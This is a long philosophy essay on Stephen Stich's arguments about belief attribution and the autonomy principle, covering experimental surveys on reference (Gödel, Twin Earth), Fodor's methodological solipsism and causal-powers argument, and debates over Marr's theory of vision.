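Stich's best-known case concerns ideological similarity. Mrs T., whom his family employed when he was a child, had followed politics closely as a young woman, and the assassination of President McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. At first she forgot recent things, such as where she had left her knitting, and later she forgot what a president does and who George Washington was. Some weeks before her death she could still answer, when asked what had happened to McKinley, that he was assassinated. But she didn't know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was, and she couldn't say whether she herself had died. (Stich idealises the real history by assuming that she lost only memories and could reason as well as ever.)

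Nearly everyone Stich asked said that Mrs. T did not believe that McKinley was assassinated. Yet the state that produced her answer had kept its causal powers. If someone had restored her other memories, it would have combined with them as before, and she would have concluded that McKinley was dead. She had lost the surrounding beliefs. Stich says that her belief gradually became less and less the belief that McKinley was assassinated, so there was no moment at which she stopped believing it.

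Stich then imagines Mrs T. in a different context, where she sees her husband apparently suffering painful electric shocks. She can stop the shocks by pressing a red button if McKinley was assassinated, or a green one if he was not. She rushes to the red button. Stich finds it nearly impossible to avoid saying that she does so because she believes that McKinley was assassinated.

One could object that Mrs T. believes only that the *sentence* "McKinley was assassinated" is true, which would be enough to lead her to press the right button. The button story would then show only that people speak loosely when the exact content doesn't matter, and strictly speaking, she would still lack the belief. Stich could answer that Alice's case shows the same shift, and that there is no obvious point at which loose talk about a child's grasp of physics becomes strict. That seems right about Alice, but Mrs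 T. knows so little about death that I would not rely much on the button story alone.

### The believer's world and the speaker's purposes

Mrs T.'s case doesn't depend on her surroundings, since a duplicate of her would have lost the same memories. So two of Stich's conclusions are distinct. The first is that what people believe varies with the world they live in, because reference does. Stich had already reached this conclusion in 1978, using distant planets as his example instead of greengrocers. The second is that a belief attribution varies with who makes it and why, even if nothing about the believer or the believer's world changes.

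Stich holds that the same sentence about what a dog believes at a given time can be true in one conversation and false in another. Suppose a dog called Fido chases a squirrel down an alley and barks at the foot of an oak tree. We would naturally say that Fido believes the squirrel is up the tree. That description no longer sounds right once a sceptic asks whether Fido knows that squirrels are animals, or would care if he had been chasing a machine that looked and smelled like a squirrel.

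Belief attribution depends on the speaker as well as the conversation, because the speaker's own mind is the standard of comparison. According to the anthropologist Evans-Pritchard, many of the Nuer believe that a cucumber used in certain rituals is an ox. On Stich's account, to understand this a hearer has to imagine someone like himself sincerely saying that a cucumber is an ox, and the easiest way to do that is to imagine that the person has gone mad. This would explain why people often suspect the believers of irrationality when they first hear such a report, and why the suspicion tends to fade as they learn more about the believers' way of life. But the more of that way of life they have to take into account, the less clear it is that the English sentence "a cucumber is an ox" expresses the belief.

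If critics of the autonomy principle are right that psychology may refer freely to vegetables, lakes and other speakers, it would not be a problem that beliefs vary with the believer's world. A psychologist could record which vegetable Robin's word applies to, much as a biologist records where an animal lives. But a law about everyone who believes that p would still cover different people depending on who stated it and for what purpose. Two psychologists could disagree about whether the law covered Fido while agreeing on all the facts about Fido.

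Such a science might also cover too few subjects. Aydede explains this worry in *Syntax, Content and Functionalism* (1997), though he thinks Stich is wrong about content. Any content that psychologists assign to someone will reflect how much that person resembles them, so they are bound to miss generalisations about children, people from unfamiliar cultures, people with cognitive impairments, and the higher animals. Stich imagines a series of men who each lack one more inferential ability than the last. A later man still affirms that if it's raining he should take his umbrella, but concludes nothing when he learns that it's raining. Stich is strongly inclined to say that the man no longer believes the conditional. There might be good laws about how reasoning breaks down, but psychologists would have trouble stating them in terms of what these men believe.

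### Vague terms in working sciences

An obvious reply is that many useful terms are vague or depend on context. Ecologists study forests even though nobody can say exactly how many trees make a forest.

Stich himself argued that judgements of similarity can be precise. If a visitor to a gallery remarks that a Velázquez portrait is very similar to a Rembrandt, the remark is vague, and would stay true if the man in the Rembrandt weren't wearing earrings. If an expert with a microscope says the same of the Rembrandt and a forgery, the standard is much stricter, and a forgery without the earrings would fail it. Stich wanted the example to explain why changing a single word can sometimes turn a true belief attribution into a false one. But it also helps his opponents, because if the context can set an exact standard for comparing paintings, psychologists can presumably set one in their laboratories.

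Stich therefore has to show more than that folk psychology is vague. In *Stephen Stich's From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, a critical study of the 1983 book, Marras takes Stich's charge to be that folk psychology sorts mental states in a way that is "irremediably" vague and relative to context and observer, and therefore unsuited to scientific explanation. Marras considers this subtler than the Churchlands' complaint that folk psychology is a degenerating theory. But the charge succeeds only if psychologists could not remedy these faults.

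A concept that is relative to an observer can still be useful in science. Velocity is relative to a frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting it from one frame to another. Nobody has such rules for belief attributions. Stich offers no formula for weighing the three kinds of similarity and leaves that job to people who write computer simulations of thinking. So the comparison with other useful terms doesn't fully answer him. But he hasn't shown that psychologists couldn't agree on a standard for a particular purpose, even if ordinary speakers never do.

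Moore (2021), in *Belief and Cognitive Science*, agrees that context decides whether two beliefs count as the same. A schoolchild and a physicist who both believe that the moon's gravity causes the tides share a belief in some respects but not in others. Moore still argues that belief is useful to science, because the concept scientists use is an abstraction from everyday talk that they can refine as they learn more. His main example is research on how infants understand other minds. This defence is plausible, but it may not save the belief-desire thesis, which is about beliefs as people ordinarily conceive of them. Whether it does depends largely on how far the refined concept has moved from the ordinary one.

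One can also accept that beliefs depend on an observer without expecting cognitive science to find them. The dissertation *How Beliefs Are Like Colors* holds that having a belief means living in a pattern that an actual attributor identifies. It distinguishes such beliefs from the states that some cognitive scientists posit.

The success of some sciences that talk about beliefs is harder for Stich to explain. In *Replies to Critics*, he mentions research on biases in how people form beliefs, and on how children come to understand mental states and why autism interferes with this. He agrees that these fields are flourishing and calls their success a puzzle, since on his account everyday attributions give the same description to very different states, including those of Einstein, a brain-damaged person and a dog. His account also implies that young children should be among the hardest subjects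 for psychologists to describe. The researchers might be using a different notion of content, but he thinks this unlikely. If they aren't, the 1983 argument overstated the damage that context-sensitivity does.

By then Stich had also come to doubt the evidence for the account. It consisted of what he and a handful of colleagues and graduate students were inclined to say about imaginary cases, and he saw no good reason to assume that other people would say the same.

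## What surveys say about ordinary judgements

Surveys can show what other people would say, and Stich helped to run one of the first. In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style*, Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich (2004) asked students in New Jersey and Hong Kong whom a speaker is talking about when he uses a certain name. They did not ask what anyone believes, and neither did most later researchers, so the results bear only indirectly on Stich's argument.

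### Whom "Gödel" refers to

The survey used a story that Saul Kripke had told against *descriptivism*, the theory that a name refers to whoever fits the description speakers associate with it. Kripke favoured a *causal-historical* account, on which a name refers to the person who first received it, and each new speaker picks up the use from an earlier one. In the students' version, John has heard only that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact, a man called Schmidt did the work, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. When John says "Gödel", is he talking about the discoverer or the man who took the credit? Descriptivists have to say the discoverer. Kripke thought it was plainly the other man, and according to Machery and colleagues almost all philosophers agree with him.

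Each student answered two questions of this sort and scored a point for each answer that agreed with Kripke's. The 31 Western students averaged 1.13 points out of 2 (about 57 per cent), and the 41 Chinese students averaged 0.63 (about 32 per cent). The groups did not differ significantly on two further stories, modelled on Kripke's example of the prophet Jonah, in which nobody fits the description. The cultural difference got most of the attention, but the American figure matters as much here, because philosophers had treated Kripke's verdict as universal and little more than half of the answers agreed with it even at Rutgers.

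The Hong Kong students had read the stories in English, but *What is in a name* (2018) reports a similar difference by age seven between English-speaking children in the United States and Chinese-speaking children in China.

A meta-analysis of this work pooled 13 studies with 4,691 participants. In direct replications of the Gödel story, 55 per cent of Western answers and 36 per cent of East Asian ones agreed with Kripke. Across all the stories, the gap was smaller, at 58 per cent against 50, and results varied so much between studies that a new study could easily fail to find a gap. More recent replications with over 2,000 Mandarin speakers found a robust cultural difference for the Gödel story, but no consistent one for Jonah or Twin Earth.

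Critics complained that "talking about" is ambiguous, since it could mean the person John has in mind or the person the name stands for in the language. Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, thought that researchers should test how people use names, not their opinions about reference. They had participants produce sentences containing the name, and the results counted decisively against classical description theories. They also told participants a similar story about a man called Tsu Ch'ung Chih, who stole an astronomical discovery, and about four in five agreed it was true that he was a thief and a liar.

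Toorman and Haukioja, in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, suspect that people who give Kripke's answer are often just repeating what was in the story. They rewrote the stories with invented words for tools and games. One is about a "magnometer", which everybody thinks measures magnetic fields but which in fact measures the spectrum of light. A word for a tool presumably applies to things because of what they are for, so the causal-historical theory should be false of it, and few people should give the answer that supposedly supports the theory. In a first experiment with 105 British participants, 57 per cent gave that answer to a tool version of the Gödel story, almost exactly the share who had given it to the original. In a second, with 1,193 recruits, 49 per cent gave it for the tool and 74 per cent for Gödel. So the questions do seem to be sensitive to some difference between names and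 tool words, but about half of the participants gave the "causal-historical" answer for tools, where it should have been rare.

None of this does much harm to Stich's own example of a name, the case of the two Kripkes. A descriptivist would say that Stich's "Saul Kripke" refers to whoever fits a description such as "the man of that name whose lectures I heard". On Earth that is the Kripke who lectured here, and on the distant planet it is the one who lectured there. The two theories disagree about why the name refers to a different man on each planet, but not about whether it does. Someone who sides with the descriptivists about Gödel can still agree that, if the two Kripkes were born where Stich's story puts them, his belief is true and his duplicate's is false. (The real Kripke was born in New York and grew up in Nebraska, but the example needs only two men with different birthplaces.)

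### Whether the liquid on Twin Earth is water

The lizard case is more vulnerable to survey evidence, because Stich himself said it depended on Putnam being right about "water". Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, presented Putnam's story and parallel stories about gold and tigers to people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants in the first experiment could say that the liquid was water, that it was not water, or that it was water in one sense but, thinking about what it really means to be water, not in another. Of the 600 recruits, 391 passed the comprehension checks. Among those who had read about the liquid, 54 per cent chose the two-sense answer, 25 per cent said it was not water, and 21 per cent said it was. The two-sense answer was also the most popular for gold (68 per cent) and tigers (42 per cent).

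People easily agree with statements that begin "there's a sense in which". Tobia and colleagues cite a study in which some people agreed both that tomatoes are in a sense vegetables and that in a sense they are not. But their own participants did not agree indiscriminately. When the liquid also looked and behaved nothing like water, 81 per cent said flatly that it was not water. In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the statement separately on a scale from 1 to 7. For things that looked like the familiar kind, the average was 4.73 for "there is a sense in which it is" and 4.39 for "there is a sense in which it is not", both slightly above the midpoint of 4.

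Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä, in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), also found that ordinary speakers care about both appearance and underlying nature. The more a new sample resembled the standard ones, the more willing participants were to count it as the same kind. An older study by Malt, which Tobia and colleagues describe, suggests that even on Earth, chemistry alone doesn't determine what people call water. People estimated that tea is 91 per cent H2O and salt water only 83 per cent, but we normally call salt water, and not tea, "water".

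If XYZ is water in one sense, the lizard case loses some of its force. Stich's ancestor is wrong and the ancestor's duplicate right only if the ancestor's word "water" excludes XYZ and the duplicate's excludes H2O. In the sense based on appearance, the word covers both liquids on both planets. Lizards then dissolve in one kind of water but not the other. Whether or not that makes "lizards dissolve in water" true, the answer is the same for both men, so Stich's test shows no difference between their beliefs.

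### From words to beliefs

No survey seems to have asked whether a person and a duplicate believe the same thing, which is the question that matters most to Stich's argument. The closest evidence is an anecdote from 2005, when a reader called Deniz wrote to the website AskPhilosophers after trying the Twin Earth story on various people. Deniz reported that they all thought Oscar's concept of water had the same meaning as his duplicate's. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (2005) replied by restating Putnam's view.

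When Oscar's duplicate says "water quenches thirst", one could ask whether the liquid in his lakes is water, what his word "water" applies to, or whether he believes what Oscar believes. These are separate questions about a liquid, a word and a belief. One could consistently say that the liquid is not water, that his word applies to XYZ, and that he and Oscar still share a belief. Putnam said roughly this in 1973.

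According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge extended the argument from the meanings of words to beliefs by appealing to how people attribute beliefs to one another. Ludwig, in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, describes the traditional picture behind this inference, on which concepts play the role in thoughts that words play in sentences, and words with the same meaning express the same concept. On that picture, anyone who thinks the duplicate's "water" means something different should refuse to say that the duplicate believes water quenches thirst.

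Even if everyone agreed with Putnam about the word "water", the surveys could not establish that people would attribute different beliefs to duplicates. An American explaining why Robin turned down the salad, for instance, may well say that Robin thinks chicory is bitter, although Robin's word "chicory" applies to endive. The surveys can do more to undermine the claim, because people who are happy to call XYZ water have no obvious reason to deny that Oscar's duplicate has beliefs about water.

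Some researchers have asked people about belief itself, though not about the believer's surroundings. Rose, Buckwalter and Turri (2014), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions*, studied delusions such as Capgras syndrome, in which patients say that impostors have replaced their loved ones. Many philosophers deny that these are beliefs, or at least ordinary ones, because the patients often don't act or feel as if they were true. In five studies, lay people treated them as typical beliefs. In a later study, 5,788 people in 22 countries read one of two versions of a story about a married couple. One spouse's behaviour fitted what he said in one version but not in the other. The mismatch did not undermine the attribution of belief, so people seem to disregard the rest of what someone does when he sincerely asserts something.

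This fits one part of Stich's account, since he compares the believer's state with the one that would lead the speaker to assert the sentence. It fits less well with his view that a rough likeness in causal pattern is basic, unless assertion counts for far more than the rest of the pattern. It also raises the question of why nearly everyone Stich asked denied that Mrs T. believed what she said about McKinley. They may have thought that she no longer understood the words, a problem Capgras patients don't have. A rule that people believe what they sincerely say cannot settle whether duplicates share a belief, because Oscar and his duplicate both say "water quenches thirst" and the dispute is over whether they have said the same thing.

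### What mixed answers would mean

If someone ran the missing survey and the answers were as divided as they are about XYZ, the result would weaken Stich's 1978 argument, which depends on duplicates differing in belief as people ordinarily understand belief. If most people said that the two men have the same belief in one sense and different beliefs in another, a defender of folk psychology could reply that psychology uses the first sense. The result would fit Stich's later account better, because he expected people to be inclined towards both answers.

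A split would not by itself confirm that account, though. Guessing also produces answers near 50 per cent. People might also have settled views that differ from one person to the next, which is one way to read the results on Chinese and American children. For Stich to be right, the same person must judge differently when the purpose of the conversation changes.

There is some evidence of this for words. Genone and Lombrozo, in *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference* (2012), extended the research on names to concepts of kinds and found that individuals did not consistently follow either theory. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference*, argue that a word for a natural kind sometimes has a causal-historical reading and sometimes a descriptivist one, depending on the conversational setting. Tobia and colleagues predicted that people forced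 to choose how to classify a liquid would go by its chemistry if a chemist wanted a 12 ml sample of water, and by its appearance if a mother was telling her child not to play in the water. In an earlier version of their paper, they report that such cues did change how people classified the liquid.

That is the right sort of evidence for Stich, but it concerns liquids rather than believers. A result about "water" also might not carry over to "chicory" or "arthritis". *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) concludes that no single theory is likely to fit all natural kind terms, and that some are probably descriptive, some causal-historical, some ambiguous and some a mixture.

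### Whether lay answers are good evidence

Many philosophers doubt that theories of content should be tested against surveys. One common reply, which Maćkiewicz (2023) calls the expertise defence, is that trained philosophers judge puzzling cases more reliably than other people, so findings about the public need not apply to them. Martí points out that experimental philosophers do not set out to collect carefully considered answers, and asks what use anyone should make of first reactions.

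These worries are reasonable when surveys are used to find out what content really is, but they have less force when surveys are used to test Stich's premise, which is about beliefs as ordinary people conceive of them. An expert on reference is not automatically an expert on what other people mean by "believes", and philosophers learn the accepted verdict on Twin Earth as part of their training. *Against Arguments from Reference*, by Mallon, Machery and colleagues, again including Stich, went further and urged philosophers to stop drawing conclusions from theories of reference, because the judgements that support those theories vary between cultures and individuals. By that standard, Stich should also have stopped relying on the case of the lizards.

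A more serious difficulty is that answering a question about a distant planet is not much like attributing beliefs in daily life. Devitt and Porot's remedy for names would work here too. A researcher could show people Robin refusing the salad, then ask one group to explain why he refused it and another to correct his mistake. The researcher would count how often each group said "chicory" and "endive". If Stich is right, the group explaining the refusal should say "chicory" more often than the group correcting the mistake.

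## Must psychology ignore the environment?

Even if surveys confirmed all of Stich's assumptions about belief, his conclusion would still depend on the autonomy principle, which limits explanatory psychology to properties that duplicates share. In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, he presented the principle as a rule that psychologists already followed when choosing their concepts. He thought theories that followed it had done well, and that some basic metaphysical convictions also favoured it. He left those convictions for another paper, so the 1978 case rests mostly on a few comparisons between belief and states such as knowledge and memory.

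### What knowledge adds to belief

Suppose Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number. He writes this because he believes it. He may also know it, but Stich argues that knowing it makes no difference to what he writes. If the person who told Jones about prime numbers had only been guessing, Jones would not have known the answer, but he would still have written it. The same goes for memory, since the man who watched the Watergate hearings and his duplicate will describe them in the same words.

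Stich calls states like knowing and remembering "hybrids". Knowing something consists of believing it plus some further facts, such as that the belief is true. A psychologist who wants to explain behaviour can appeal to the belief and ignore the further facts.

The comparison with knowledge is less helpful when the state in question is belief. A psychologist who sets knowledge aside can still use belief to explain what Jones wrote. But if a belief about water is also a hybrid, a psychologist who sets the water aside must explain behavior with some other state, and Stich doubts that this state would be a belief at all. So a reader could accept what he says about knowledge and still resist the next step, because no familiar state can replace belief in these explanations.

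Knowledge also seems to help explain why people succeed. Someone who knows the shop shuts at nine will usually come home with milk, while someone who has only guessed may not. Stich could answer that both walk to the shop, and that psychology has to explain only the walk. But that answer depends on what counts as behaviour, and so does his next argument.

### A duplicate takes someone's place

Stich defended the principle more fully in his 1983 book. In his example, someone builds a duplicate of you, kidnaps you in the night and leaves the duplicate in your bed. In the morning the duplicate goes to work and tells your usual jokes. Your family and friends notice nothing, and neither does the duplicate. Psychology is supposed to explain behaviour, so if you and the duplicate would behave in exactly the same way, any property that only one of you has must be irrelevant to psychology.

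*Stich, Content, Prediction, and Explanation in Cognitive Science* (1990) treats this version of the argument as an objection to any theory that explains thinking by the content of mental states, not only those that appeal to beliefs and desires. If the argument works, such explanations may be possible, but they do not belong to cognitive science.

However, the duplicate does not do everything you would have done. Suppose you have agreed to sell your old car. The duplicate signs the papers and takes the money just as you would have, but he has not sold the car, because he doesn't own it. He also can't keep a promise you made, since he never promised anything.

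Stich answers that psychology only has to explain behaviour under descriptions that, if true of a person in a given setting, would also be true of any duplicate of that person in the same setting. "Signed the papers" meets this condition, but "sold the car" does not, because selling the car consists of signing the papers together with some legal facts about ownership. Psychologists aren't expected to explain those legal facts.

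The restriction is milder than it may sound, because psychology can still describe behaviour as more than muscle movements. For example, it can say that someone reached for the cup on the left, since a duplicate in the same chair would reach for the same cup. Fodor (1980), in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, also points out that no theory explains an action under every description. A theory of the mental causes of Elizabeth Bennet's behaviour might explain why she was rude to Darcy, whom she eventually marries, but it could hardly explain why she insulted her future husband.

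But an externalist will think that psychology should explain people's requests, and that the duplicates in Putnam's story make different requests. Oscar asks for water, and his duplicate on Twin Earth asks for XYZ. Stich can describe them both as uttering the words "a glass of water, please". But if he prefers that description only because duplicates share it, he is applying the autonomy principle to behaviour in order to defend it for mental states, and anyone who doubts the principle will doubt both applications. The car example does not settle the matter, because hardly anyone thinks that owning a car is psychological, whereas what somebody is asking for seems to be.

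Stich can avoid the circle if he has an independent reason for the restriction. Fodor suggests one when he says that it is an empirical question which descriptions of behaviour reveal its regular connections with its causes. He is willing to bet on descriptions that ignore much of the context. This position is respectable, but it means the principle could turn out to be false, and imagining a kidnapping is not enough to establish it.

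### Methodological solipsism

Fodor reached nearly the same rule as Stich by thinking about computers. He held that mental processes are computations on mental representations, such as the sentences in his language of thought, and that these computations depend on the representations' form, or roughly their shape, not on their meaning or truth. He called this claim the *formality condition*. It implies that there can be no psychology of knowledge, since knowledge requires truth, or of seeing as people ordinarily understand it, since nobody can see what is not there.

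Fodor models the mind as a computer with a memory tape and devices, which he calls oracles, that write information about the surroundings on the tape. The oracles correspond to the senses. What the computer does next depends only on the marks they write, so it would do the same thing if a deceptive demon typed those marks instead. Fodor therefore recommended that psychologists adopt *methodological solipsism*, which means studying the mind as if nothing outside it mattered, while accepting that an outside world exists.

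One of Fodor's examples is a program by Terry Winograd that could arrange blocks on request, report on where they were and discuss its plans more or less in English. The blocks did not exist, but Winograd had set up the machine's memory to contain the data it would have contained if they had. Fodor describes the machine as "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". He says that all its beliefs were false, and that this made no difference to how it worked.

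Fodor also argued from ordinary explanations of behaviour. Suppose John wants to meet the girl who lives next door. If that is how he thinks of her, he will probably call on his neighbour. But suppose instead that the girl he wants to meet happens to live next door, and he believes she is in Latvia. It is still true of the girl next door that John wants to meet her, but nobody could use this to predict that he will knock on her door. Likewise, what Oedipus does depends on whether he thinks of the woman he wants to marry as Jocasta or as his mother. To explain what people do, a psychologist has to know how they represent things to themselves.

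This is right, but it does not show that a psychologist can ignore what the representations are about. A description of a belief can reflect both how the believer thinks of something and what that thing is. Burge's descriptions of the arthritis patient do both, because not every term for the same disease could replace "arthritis" in them. Fodor himself noticed the difficulty. He imagined two people who each thought "Lake Erie is wet" about a different body of water called Lake Erie. He was inclined to say that they had different thoughts, though he was also somewhat inclined to say that they had the same one. He therefore kept two ways of classifying thoughts, and used the purely formal one to explain what causes behaviour.

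The comparison with computers has a similar gap. A machine has no access to what its symbols stand for, so what they stand for cannot affect what the machine does next. But this does not mean that a scientist studying the machine must ignore what the symbols stand for. A thermostat's switch responds only to the bending of a metal strip, but an engineer may still classify the strip's positions by the room temperatures they indicate.

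Fodor agreed that somebody ought to study how representations relate to the world. He called this "naturalistic" psychology and thought nobody would ever manage it. He argued that to state laws about thoughts and the things they are about, psychologists would need a scientific description of those things, so they would have to wait for the other sciences to finish. This argument proves too much, since by the same reasoning ecologists could not study how animals depend on their surroundings until chemists and physicists had finished describing those surroundings.

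### Causal powers and a dime

In his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, Fodor tried to show that any scientific psychology must treat duplicates alike, whether or not the mind is a computer. He began with a deliberately silly theory of physics, in which every particle in the universe is an "H-particle" while his dime is heads up and a "T-particle" while it is tails up. Turning over the dime changes every particle from one kind to the other. No physicist would use these categories, and Fodor thought this was because they have nothing to do with what a particle can cause. His argument can be put in four steps.

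1. Sciences classify things by their causal powers.
2. Two things have the same causal powers if and only if they would have the same effects in all the same contexts.
3. The mental states of duplicates would have the same effects in all the same contexts.
4. Therefore a scientific psychology must classify the mental states of duplicates in the same way.

The second step requires a comparison across the same contexts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why with an astronaut on the Moon, who can easily lift a hundred-kilogram weight that someone on Earth cannot move. This doesn't make the astronaut stronger. To find out who is stronger, one has to compare what each could lift in the same place. Similarly, Oscar gets water when he turns on a tap and his duplicate gets XYZ, but this shows only that their taps supply different liquids.

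An externalist can reply that the duplicates' mental states do have different effects, since one causes a request for water and the other a request for XYZ. Fodor answered that, by this reasoning, their brain states would also have different effects and so count as different kinds of brain state, which is absurd because the brains are exactly alike.

Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, tests this answer on two answering machines. One is made for single people and plays the message "I love you. Please leave a message." The other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel and plays "Isle of View. Please leave a message." The machines are physically identical and make the same sounds. A linguist would say that the messages differ, and an engineer would say that the machines are the same. Both are right, because the message depends partly on where the machine is. In the same way, two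 identical brains could produce different behaviour. Fodor's answer works only if identical brains must produce identical behaviour, which externalists deny.

Egan's example does not help externalists, though. If a difference between two actions does not prove that the agents' brains differ, it does not prove that their mental states differ either, because the surroundings might account for the whole difference. Externalists therefore need some further reason to think the mental states differ.

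Fodor also worried that if the liquid in the lakes could give duplicates different mental states without affecting their brains, it would seem to act on their minds at a distance. Burge replied that this confuses causing a state with classifying it. Causes act locally, so the lake affects Oscar only through his senses. But scientists may take the lake into account when they decide what kind of state he is in, and this requires no action at a distance, because classifying a state does not change it.

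Egan points out that scientists often classify things by their history or surroundings. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by how they formed. If animals exactly like pterodactyls evolved from different ancestors, biologists would count them as a new species. Stich lists Burge, Patricia Kitcher, Joseph Owens and Lynne Rudder Baker among the critics who say that psychology need not restrict itself to what duplicates share, and in fact does not.

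These examples refute the claim that every science classifies things by their internal make-up. They are weaker evidence about how to explain a particular event. If a rock breaks a window, it makes no difference whether the rock is igneous, so long as its weight, hardness and speed are the same. Stich's principle concerns the explanation of behaviour, so he could accept that geologists and biologists classify things by their history.

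Burge's example of the heart is more relevant, because it is about what something does. Imagine an organ that is physically like a heart but whose function is to pump waste. A surgeon could replace either organ with the other, so by Fodor's test they have the same powers. Burge thinks it would still be reasonable to distinguish them, because scientists usually identify an organ's powers relative to its normal environment. That seems right if we are asking what the organ does for the animal, or when it is failing, but an explanation of how its muscle contracts would be the same for both organs.

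### Planets and coins

Fodor came to accept that relational properties are common in science. Being a planet, for example, depends on orbiting a star. He therefore needed a test that would admit being a planet but exclude having a belief with a particular wide content. The test also had to exclude the silly property of living in a universe where a certain coin landed heads. He proposed one in 1991, and Baker (1994) explains and attacks it in *Content and Context*.

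Fodor's test applies when a difference between two causes is responsible for a difference between their effects. He says that the causes differ in their causal powers only if the connection between these differences is not a conceptual truth. Suppose that thinking about topology gives people headaches. Nobody could work this out from the concepts of topology and headaches, so the connection passes the test. But Oscar's thoughts about water lead him to drill for water, and his duplicate's thoughts about XYZ lead him to drill for XYZ. Fodor thinks that this connection is conceptual, since drilling counts as drilling *for water* because a thought about water is behind it. If so, the difference between their thoughts is only a difference in how they are described.

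Stich found a way around the first version of the test. Suppose that water is President Bush's favourite drink. It is not a conceptual truth that people who think about water do things that concern Bush's favourite drink, so the difference would pass. To block this, Fodor added a clause that disqualifies a difference if the new description of the effect follows from a conceptual truth and a further fact, such as the fact about Bush.

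Baker's counterexample uses the word "jade", which in English covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. She imagines another community in which the same-sounding word covers only jadeite. A woman in the first community has a duplicate in the second, and neither knows that there are two minerals. Each appears on a quiz show, where the host asks her to identify a piece of nephrite. Each says "The stone is jade." The first woman wins the grand prize, and her duplicate wins nothing. Their beliefs have different truth conditions, and Baker argues that this explains the different outcomes. The connection between the belief and winning is not conceptual, since on any other occasion the same belief would not have produced a winning answer.

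A defender of Fodor could reply that the difference in outcome came from the studios. If someone had swapped the two women before the show, the duplicate's "jade" would presumably have won the prize, because the judges would have taken her to be speaking their own language. This reply brings back the test of comparing effects in the same contexts. Baker argues that any version of that test strict enough to exclude wide content would also exclude other relational properties, such as being a planet. A ball of rock exactly like the Earth but drifting far from any star isn't a planet. Yet if it were put into the Earth's orbit at the right speed, it would go round the sun just as the Earth does. It therefore seems to have the same powers as a planet, so on the strict test being a planet makes no difference to a thing's powers.

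Baker's argument is the stronger one. She claims only that no general principle about relational properties forbids psychology from using wide content, not that psychology must use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gaukroger defended an argument like Fodor's as recently as 2017. David Chalmers also takes the relations between duplicates' thoughts and their different surroundings to be typically conceptual, not causal, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

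### Marr's theory of vision

If general principles can't settle the matter, it makes sense to look at what psychologists do, as Robert Francescotti recommends. Philosophers have argued most about David Marr's 1982 theory of vision. Marr wanted to explain how the visual system works out the three-dimensional shapes of things from the two-dimensional images on the retina. He described vision at three levels: which function the system computes, the steps it takes to do so, and how the nervous system carries out those steps.

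The system starts with the image. It builds a "primal sketch", which records where light intensity changes across the image, and later a "2.5-D sketch", which records how far away the visible surfaces are and which way they face. Many different arrangements of objects could produce the same image. According to Marr, the system handles this ambiguity using built-in assumptions about the world.

Shimon Ullman's *rigidity assumption* is an example. If a set of moving points in the image could come from a single rigid body, the visual system assumes that they do. Ullman proved that three views of four points that do not all lie in one plane are enough to determine the three-dimensional structure of a rigid body. The proof assumes that each view is a parallel projection, without perspective. Most things around us are rigid, so a system that makes this assumption will usually get their shapes right,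 but it would often get them wrong if most things changed shape as they moved.

Burge (1986) argued that Marr's theory classifies some visual states by their relations to the perceiver's surroundings. Egan sets out his reasoning in seven steps, which come to this:

1. Marr's theory explains vision partly by what visual states represent.
2. What a visual state represents depends on the physical things that normally cause it and to which it normally applies.
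3. If different things had regularly caused the state, it would have represented something different.
4. Those other things could have had exactly the same physical effects on the perceiver's eyes and nerves, perhaps because the laws of optics were different too.
5. Two perceivers with the same physical history could therefore have visual states with different content.
6. Marr's theory classifies some visual states by their content.
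7. Marr's theory therefore puts some states of physically identical perceivers in different classes, so individualism is false of it.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge also used the example of seeing cracks or shadows on a pavement. Suppose small shadows normally cause a certain visual state. On Burge's view, the state represents a shadow, and someone who is in it because of a small crack has mistaken the crack for a shadow. In a world where light behaved differently, cracks might normally cause the same state in a perceiver with the same brain, and the state would then represent a crack.

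Gabriel Segal rejects the second step. He agrees with Burge that visual states have content in Marr's theory, but he thinks that physically identical perceivers share it. The state might, for instance, represent the kind of thin dark mark that either a shadow or a crack could make. Segal argues that what a state represents depends closely on what the next stage of processing uses, and that the next stage would treat the two cases alike. Egan objects that such a content would have to cover every possible normal cause of the state, and that such a long list would explain nothing that the pattern in the image did not already explain.

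Egan herself rejects the first step. She argues that the basic elements of the primal sketch are features of the image, such as blobs and the ends of lines, not objects in the world. Marr did talk about surfaces and shapes, but she thinks this talk helps readers understand the theory and isn't part of it, much as Niels Bohr used familiar notions to present his theory of the atom. If one of Marr's subjects moved to a world with different optics, her visual system would compute the same functions by the same steps. Egan says it would be odd if Marr's theory were no longer true of that subject.

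Egan's argument is strong as an account of how the visual system processes an image. But she also thinks that a theory of vision should help explain how seeing contributes to people's success or failure in dealing with their surroundings, and that Marr's talk of surfaces and shapes does this. If the theory should help explain success, it is hard to regard that talk as a mere aid to the reader. The rigidity assumption leads the system to the right shape in one world and the wrong shape in another, and a theory that mentioned only the image could not specify which shape was right. Egan could answer that psychologists get this explanation by adding facts about the environment to a theory of the mechanism. Both sides can then agree on all the facts about vision while disagreeing about whether the facts about the environment are part of Marr's theory.

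Philosophers disagree about whether psychology must ignore the environment. Egan, in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, says that Kitcher and Martin Davies agree with Burge that Marr's theory violates individualism. But *Content, Computation and Externalism* reports that most philosophers deny that the content of mental representations helps to determine their computational type.

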